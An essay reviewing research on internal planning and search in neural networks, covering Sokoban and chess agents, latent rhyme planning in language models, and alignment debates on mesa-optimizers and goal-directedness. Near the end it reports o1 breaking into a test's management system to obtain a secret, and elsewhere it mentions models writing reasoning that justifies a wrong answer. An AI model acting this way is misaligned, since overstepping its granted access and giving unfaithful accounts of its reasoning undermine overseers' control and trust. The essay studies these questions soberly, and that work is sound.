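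Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a check on the Sokoban results. They gave a group of AI agents the trained network and the research question, without internet access or the original findings. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 percent of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from Bush and colleagues' work, though they did less well on interventions than on probes. The replication isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on both papers and the original paper may have been in the models' training data. But two other research systems using some of the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

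### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism that produces these plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store paths, which they called path channels. In a "down" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go down. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next action or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

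To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the others lowered it by 10.5 percent. There are more path channels than others, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3 percent, so their number doesn't fully explain the difference.

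The researchers also edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Agent's action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Channels that pass on the next action | 99.7% |
| Box movements, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
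| Agent movements, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The score for agent movements is lower because those channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was pushing one.

The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a path beside each one. Others extend the paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels spread back along the path, erasing it. If two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

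The extension kernels amount to part of a world model, since they encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. The network learned this because it helped earn reward, without being trained to predict how boxes move.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately. In the main network, the mechanism that chooses between directions appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, although Hubinger and colleagues had worried that a search might bring no benefit until much of it was in place.

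### How the network reroutes a blocked plan

In one example, Taufeeque and colleagues followed a plan through a 20-by-20 level containing a dead end:

1. The network starts one path at the box and another at the target, and extends both.
2. The path from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so that direction wins and suppresses the turn.
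3. The path hits a wall, bends and continues until it hits a second wall.
4. The second wall produces a strong negative value at the end of the path. The extension kernels carry this value back towards the junction.
5. The straight path weakens at the junction, so the turn is free to grow.
6. The new path meets the one coming from the box, which completes the route.

When the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones, the network drew its path straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, taken from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened beside a square with a negative value. The change stopped the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that store moves more than about 10 steps ahead and in 48.9 percent for channels that store nearer moves, perhaps because negative values in the latter also serve other purposes, such as choosing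 between directions.

This is good evidence that the network evaluates paths, at least for whether they are possible. It extends a path, encounters an obstacle and uses that result to revise an earlier choice. In 2024, largely the same group concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans, because they could not find a representation of a plan's value. A year later, they found competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them. Failing to find search inside a network is therefore weak evidence that there isn't any, especially if researchers are looking for textbook search.

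### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and that their paper settles whether such mesa-optimizers exist. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), describe the network as having plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function". Taufeeque and colleagues call it a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. They hope researchers can use it to practise finding out what goal a network has, and so learn to detect goals that differ from the intended ones.

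The supposed value function is the strength of the paths. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, and the network follows the stronger path. The training reward falls with every step, so a longer path should be worth less, but path strength doesn't measure length. The network still usually chooses short paths because they take less time to connect the box to the target.

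The researchers showed that the network favours paths that connect quickly rather than short paths. They placed two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. In ordinary levels the two preferences look almost the same, and the difference became clear only once the researchers understood the mechanism. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a learned standard can depart from the reward.

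The goal of getting boxes onto targets is part of the kernels that start paths at targets. The experiment doesn't show that the network stores an objective that someone could read or replace. The network has an output that estimates future reward, but the researchers think it probably just counts the squares on active paths. The network chooses between routes through competition between directions, not by using that estimate. If someone moves the targets, the network will plan routes to them, so its search can be retargeted in a narrow sense. But there is no obvious way to make it line the boxes up against a wall or solve a level with as few turns as possible.

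Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, so whether the Sokoban network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. The research began with a simpler network that solved mazes. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points, but says its range of goals was too limited to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network is a richer example, but its goals are still very narrow.

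### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like MuZero, combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that chooses a move in a single pass. It learned by copying the results of tree searches run with an earlier network, an example of amortized planning. The researchers wanted to know whether it reproduces those results with heuristics alone or also looks ahead.

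The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. To exclude positions where simple heuristics were enough, they removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers counted each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.

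The network keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers can test whether it uses information about h4 when choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues changed each board slightly, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed board. In one layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of the squares with no such special role lowered it only to about 37 percent.

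They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

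These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network also represents later moves and alternative lines. Probes could still identify the seventh move, the player's fourth, but with low accuracy. The look-ahead mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, particularly if checkmate followed. It responded to this pattern whether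 it occurred over the first three moves or the third to fifth. This partly answers the worry that a transformer would have to learn each stage of a search separately.

To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. But the move probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own first move, could therefore produce the same result. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

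### When look-ahead finds the move but the network plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found that look-ahead worked in them much as it does in solved puzzles. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

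The researchers suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. They edited the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the winning move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. When the researchers ran the search that Leela learns to copy, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting.

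In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the winning move than after the move it chose. An external program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would therefore nearly always have corrected the mistake. The network did not reliably make this comparison itself when choosing a move in a single pass. Look-ahead influences its choice, but heuristics can outweigh that influence.

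Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested their causes in only one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4.

### How far the results reach

Both games have fixed rules and a board that the network can see in full. Sokoban also suits path-building unusually well, because where a box can go next depends mostly on the neighbouring squares, and the goal is a place on the same grid. A planner choosing between medical treatments has to compare outcomes that differ in kind, such as a longer life and less pain. Extending a path until it reaches a target doesn't require such comparisons, so learning to extend paths is weak evidence that a network would learn to compare different kinds of outcome.

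The DRC network's design also helps, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it runs the same layers repeatedly. It can therefore learn to extend a path by one square and reuse that step many times. In Sokoban experiments with related networks, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that the best network with a memory needed four layers, while the best one without a memory needed eight and still scored lower. Repetition may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

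Even within Sokoban, the learned procedure is tuned to the size of the training levels, which were 10 by 10 including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger grids and found that its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. It failed on simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, but multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The network had therefore learned a general way to extend paths, but its weights were only strong enough for the distances in its training levels.

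Training favoured good moves from the start for both networks, and neither was first trained to predict its environment. The Sokoban network learned from rewards for solving puzzles, and the chess network learned to copy the moves chosen by a search. The Sokoban network learned how boxes move and how to plan with that knowledge during the same training. This shows that training for success can produce a narrow kind of search, but it doesn't test whether a network that already has a rich world model, and has never been rewarded for choosing well, would learn to search.

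## Do language models plan ahead internally?

Language models are first trained to predict text, so they are a better test than the Sokoban and chess networks of whether a network with a rich world model also learns to plan. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot take it back. Yet they write long programs that run and poems that rhyme, which seems to take foresight.

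*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) considers two ways a model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. The second method would be latent planning, which means planning in the model's activations without writing the plan out.

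### Predictable words and planned words

Researchers can often train a probe to read a word from a model's activations well before the model writes it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that this is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the 8 and the 10, even though counting in twos requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also rechecked a type of result that earlier researchers had presented as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second one that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the coming animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already selected an animal by that point, the replacement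 should have changed it to the other one. This happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal stayed the same. The words before the animal also weren't specific to it, since "a small, curious" could introduce almost any of them.

A probe may also be picking up what any reader could guess from the text so far. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event was coming, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. The probes did better than guessing from overall frequencies for at least four events ahead, but the next event was the only one for which they clearly beat predictors that used the text alone. Jung and colleagues then pushed the activations of two models in the direction their probes had found. A strong enough push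 changed how many social events OLMo's stories contained but gave no comparable control over Gemma's, even though the probes predicted the next event about as well in both models.

### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter test. A model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation that does two things:

1. It causes the model to write that word later. They call this forward planning.
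2. It causes the model to write earlier words that make the later word fit. They call this backward planning.

A model continuing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This is forward planning. But the Austin representation probably doesn't help choose the word in between, which would be "is" whatever the capital.

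To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model has to write "a" or "an" before it names the profession. It can choose reliably only if it has already computed the answer, "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and the largest got more than 80 percent of them right.

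To see how the largest model did this, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce part of a model's computation using units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one concept. At the word "is", an "accountant" feature is already active. It activates other features that promote "an", and the model writes "an".

Interventions confirmed that the features affect the probability of "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero lowered that probability in cases a model had got right, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply in cases a model had got wrong. The increase also occurred in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so the mechanism exists there in a weaker form. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", probably because "a" is the usual article and a model needs a plan only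 to use "an".

A model might write "an accountant" without planning if it had memorised the phrase as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. It is much less plausible that a model has memorised "is 1" as a unit. The models with at least 8 billion weights always chose correctly. Smaller ones often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer in time to get the verb right.

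These Qwen-3 models had further training after learning to predict text, so their planning might have depended on that training. Versions without it did slightly better on "a" and "an" at most sizes. They did much worse on "is" and "are", and even the largest did not reliably choose "is". The result on "a" and "an" shows that training for prediction alone can produce backward planning, at least over a distance of one word.

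### Writing towards a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found planning over a longer distance in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise.

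The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

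This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and the researchers intervened on the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the result as evidence against the view that a next-word predictor can look only one word ahead. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the rest, or Haiku may not always plan ahead.

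Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, mostly by a simpler method. The rhyme had little effect on most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve from the first line the sound it had to match.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line to represent a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so they did some forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each line written under steering and from the original line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the different words it had written under steering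 had not made that rhyme any easier to reach.

In a few exceptions, a feature for a particular word led the model to write a short phrase ending in that word. When the researchers strengthened a "night" feature in ordinary prose, the model sometimes wrote "in the night", and a "dream" feature sometimes led to "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of attempts produced a coherent sentence that included the word and adapted to it.

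### Where the plan sits

Changing the planned word in Haiku worked only at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. Using probes, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was strongest in the largest models of each family.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other before the model wrote the second line. The table shows the share of second lines that changed to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

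| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information stored at the line break to produce the rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the first line's last word. Around layer 30 of 62, the influence moved to the line break, and five attention heads carried nearly all of the information there. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between this model and the others is too large to be due to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because two of the models that didn't show this shift are larger.

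A model can rhyme without a plan by looking back at the first line's rhyming word when it reaches the end of the second line, but it could also store a plan at that word. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models at the end of the first line and concluded that implicit planning is universal, even in models with only 1 billion weights. For their best evidence, they took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and hid the first line. Every model completed the line with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. When they steered models towards a particular answer to a question, the choice between "a" and "an" also shifted to match.

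This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, since both groups tested Qwen-3 models. Part of the difference is that Maar and colleagues counted even a small shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for lines that suited a new rhyme better than the old line did. The results are also compatible if most of the preparation for the rhyme happens in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried the rhyme forward, and these usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line.

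Very small models may not plan at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with up to 2.6 billion weights. In one of them, adding a feature for a new word at the line break made that word start the next line in 703 of 720 cases, without changing the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the added word and ends on the poem's original rhyme. When Jacopin replaced all of the same model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, and doesn't claim to refute it.

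Evidence from the largest models is scarce because few outsiders can examine them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a tool that translates activations into readable text. In one example, the text describes Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that these translations can contain false claims, so this example is weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku.

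### How many steps ahead?

Choosing a rhyme takes only one decision about the future. Finding a route through a network of connected points is closer to what a planner does, because a first step that looks good may lead to a dead end several steps later. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models to find routes and to produce strings from a formal grammar. On the grammar task, the models' activations before the first output mostly held information about the next few tokens. On route-finding, they also held a good deal of information about later steps.

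*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many steps of a route models could work out in a single forward pass, meaning one run through their layers with no written working. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the models had to discover a method. Tiny transformers managed three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven when its prompt included a few examples. Newer models may do better, but the gain from three steps to seven is small for such a large increase in size. Models that had discovered a method could apply it to routes of up to eight steps, so finding the method seems harder than carrying it out.

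Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction training encourages so little planning because the model always continues from the correct text. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", it incurs a small loss on that word, and the training text then supplies "an". A model is under more pressure to avoid mistakes when it has to continue from them, as in reinforcement learning on its own text.

They also found that the models use different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. A model appears to learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with the tasks that reduce its loss most. This counts against the idea that prediction training has already produced a general search that someone could apply to a new goal.

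### Planning text and comparing outcomes

Haiku forms a very short plan and acts on it. To count as planning by the test that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, it would also have to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for that is weak. Two candidate words were active at once and Haiku used one, but the experiments do not show that it predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one.

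Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that a language model represents the options it doesn't take. In small worlds described in text, the model chose one path, and a decoder tried to tell from its activations which of two other paths led further. The decoder was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sion stresses that the information may still be present, since a decoder can fail because it is too weak. Sion also notes that *Internal Planning in Language Models* did find information about correct but unused continuations in several tasks. Even so, a model could represent alternatives without comparing them.

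These plans also meet a narrow standard, which is whether the words suit the text. "Rabbit" is a good choice because it rhymes and makes sense after a carrot. Human poets often choose their rhymes in advance, so representing the coming rhyme would help even a model that only predicts what a poet would write next. A model writing to a landlord about a broken boiler could likewise choose a closing request early and build the letter up to it, because complaint letters usually follow that pattern. To act for the sake of an outcome, it would have to predict how the landlord would respond to different letters and send the one most likely to get the boiler repaired. None of these experiments tests whether models choose text by predicting its effects in this way.

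A language model can plan beyond the limits of latent planning by writing out its reasoning. It can list several options, work out where each leads, reject one and return to another. Each step can build on what the model has already written, so a thirty-step route, far too long for a single pass in Xu's tests, becomes thirty short problems. Developers also train models to reach correct answers through such reasoning, which directly rewards useful search.

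Xu points out that if long plans have to be written down, people can monitor them by reading the reasoning. This works better when the model is searching for an answer as it writes than when it has already reached one. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. This takes very little latent planning, because the model only has to hold one answer in its activations and write towards it, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

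## Can hard, novel tasks be solved without searching over consequences?

Researchers have found only short plans inside language models, and no clear sign that the models choose words by predicting their effects on the world. Some alignment researchers still expect this to change as tasks get harder, because they think nobody can solve a hard enough problem without searching for a solution that works. That could mean any of three things:

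- Something in the history of the solution, such as a training program or an engineer, generated candidates and kept the ones that worked.
- The system itself searches while it is solving the problem.
- The search ranks consequences in the real world, such as how people will react, and not only positions on a board or steps in a proof.

Training is a search, so any trained network is produced partly by search. But worries about AI systems manipulating people or resisting shutdown depend on search over real-world consequences.

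### The argument from plans that work

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long online conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, and Richard Ngo is another AI safety researcher. Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to predict might understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic, because it would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have a common form:

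find an x for which score(result(x)) is high

Here x is a plan or design, "result" is what would happen if someone used it, and "score" is how good that would be. The score may be simple, but the result depends on a complicated world, so x may have to be complicated too. Yudkowsky doubted that a rule book could replace the search, because covering every circumstance would take too many rules to manage.

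Ngo then proposed a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could give it the real situation as its hypothetical one. He argued that "it is the search itself that is dangerous", whatever mechanism performs it. As an example, he described a time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but following its instructions would be at least as dangerous as obeying a superintelligence with that goal.

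Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, argued that any plan that makes a company succeed almost every time must include ways of dealing with competitors, accidents and bad luck, no matter who or what wrote it. Its parts must also work together. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, just loses an orange. The corrections that keep a plan on target would, he said, by default also work against people who try to stop or redirect it.

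Yudkowsky's claim was about what training is likely to find first, not what every capable system must be like. Yudkowsky thought a "shallow mind" might, for example, prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching very deeply. But a hard problem contains many subproblems, and one general method may be easier to find than a separate trick for each, which is close to the compression argument for internal search. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a system trained to drive red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too.

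Arnold (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, develops the argument through a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth. Suppose someone asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Most conceivable plans would fail, and most that would work involve gathering money, equipment and influence, which help with almost anything. Most ways of gathering them would harm people, because a plan has to meet many further conditions to respect everything people value. The difficulty is in finding a good plan, so it remains even if the system has no goals and never acts. Reading the plans before using them helps only if the reader can recognise the harmful ones and doesn't have to read too many to find a good one.

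Arnold's argument treats the oracle as if it picked at random from all the plans that would work. Real systems are more likely to propose some plans than others. A language model asked how to cure cancer will mostly suggest laboratories, clinical trials and grant applications, because people write about those. The argument therefore applies most strongly when familiar plans fail and the search has to go far beyond them.

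### Wanting, in the behaviourist sense

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who saw language models as evidence against the older worries because the models didn't seem to want anything. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

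Soares argues that, by this definition, being good at long tasks is more or less the same as wanting things. A long project will run into unexpected problems, and a system that changed targets after every setback would rarely finish. Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. If a system like this had the wrong target, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

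MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which immediately finds another plan if an opponent blocks its first one. Nothing the opponent does will make it play less hard. MIRI also notes that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did more long-term planning than its predecessors and was more tenacious.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case of this tenacity in "Learning to Want", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. During a hacking test, o1 had to retrieve a secret from a server that wasn't running because the testers had made a mistake. It found a way into the system that managed the test, started the server itself and had it print the secret. They argue that training on many hard problems strengthens whatever helps a system get past obstacles, and that this persistence carries over to new problems. The episode is good evidence of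 wanting in Soares's sense. But the testers had asked for the secret, so the episode doesn't show that o1 had a goal of its own.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, made a similar objection in the comments on Soares's post. A language model asked how to achieve X despite obstacles will suggest sensible ways around them. If someone connects it to tools, it will often succeed, so by Soares's definition it already wants X. But a user can make it want Y by changing the prompt. Arguments about danger depend on a system having wants that people can't control or test, and Christiano thought the post switched between these two meanings of "want". The useful test is to ask the same system how to achieve Y and see whether it still works towards X.

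One of Soares's defenders replied that the post claims only that systems able to do long tasks also want things, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim almost true by definition and much less alarming. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to develop worrying wants, but saw no special connection with the length of the task. He expected these wants to come from training for high reward in many different situations, which could make a system want reward itself or something that usually accompanies it.

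Another commenter described how a system might do long tasks without long-term wants. In the example, an AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates how useful its latest actions seem for the project. The AI and the rater together pursue a six-month goal, but the AI only has to produce work that the rater will approve of. Many employees similarly contribute to long projects by trying to satisfy their managers. The method could perform badly if the rater misjudges what will help, so it is unclear whether it can compete with training on final results.

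### At what difficulty would the danger begin?

In a reply to Arnold's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The wording of the argument fits all of them equally well, but the argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing any resources. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked what puts curing cancer among the dangerous tasks.

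A commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo agreed this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard. Ngo also accepted that a highly agentic system would do many of these tasks better. But if a less agentic system could do them very well, training for good performance wouldn't necessarily produce a highly agentic one.

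Ngo hopes that an AI trained mainly on science could make major discoveries while still being comparatively bad at taking over the world. Evolution shaped people to compete for power much more than to do science, so human scientists have a great deal of agency that science may not require. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution, that an ability selected for one purpose can extend to very different ones. Our ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power, but the abilities that helped them make handaxes and outwit each other were also enough to build reactors. Scientific ability can likewise extend to gaining power.

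Ngo's question exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky and Arnold's argument. They give reasons to expect more general search as tasks get harder and more entangled with the world, but no way to calculate how much search a particular task needs. So if a system does something difficult without any visible agency, they can always say that the task wasn't hard enough. Particular achievements can still show what kind of search they required.

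### Grandmaster chess without a search program

Chess engines traditionally owe much of their strength to looking ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play without a program that looks ahead for it. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without simulating the opponent's replies.

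In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. Part of the gap is probably because people tend to resign when losing badly, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the game to win.

When the network was far ahead, it gave many moves a nearly 100 percent chance of winning, and it could move from one winning position to another without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers therefore added a rule that used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves if the network rated them all above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. They also added a check for repeated positions, because a player can claim a draw once a position has occurred three times, and the network's only input was the current position.

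The wandering fits Soares's argument quite well. The network was excellent at judging single moves but poor at sticking to one way of winning, and the fix was to bring back a program that searches. However, a better-trained network might not need search. For example, if its training target had included the number of moves left until checkmate, it would have had a basis for choosing faster wins.

The search was done in advance, to produce the training data. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15 billion estimates would take about 24 years to compute on a single processor, and the network learned to approximate them. This is amortized planning on a very large scale. Even during play, the program generates candidate moves, scores them with a learned estimate instead of a rollout, and keeps the best. The network might also look ahead internally, as Leela's does, but we can't tell from its playing strength.

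Yudkowsky described cats similarly in the conversation with Ngo. A cat that fails to catch a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain, and later it catches mice largely by using the adjusted patterns. There might be very little search inside the cat when it pounces, because much of the selection happened earlier, through evolution and learning. The chess result is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's position, but it counts against the stronger claim that excellent play in a complicated game requires a long search at the moment of choosing.

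The network must do more than look up stored positions, because chess games soon reach positions that no one has played before. But this is a limited kind of novelty. The rules never change, and the researchers already had a program, Stockfish, that could solve billions of similar problems. No comparable program exists for finding cures for uncured diseases. Amortization can reduce the computation an existing search requires, and a network may generalise somewhat beyond its examples, but someone has to produce good examples first.

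### Two mathematical discoveries

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had no known solution to copy. One was the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number can grow only slightly faster than n, and most experts agreed. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof uses advanced ideas from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had thought relevant to the problem.

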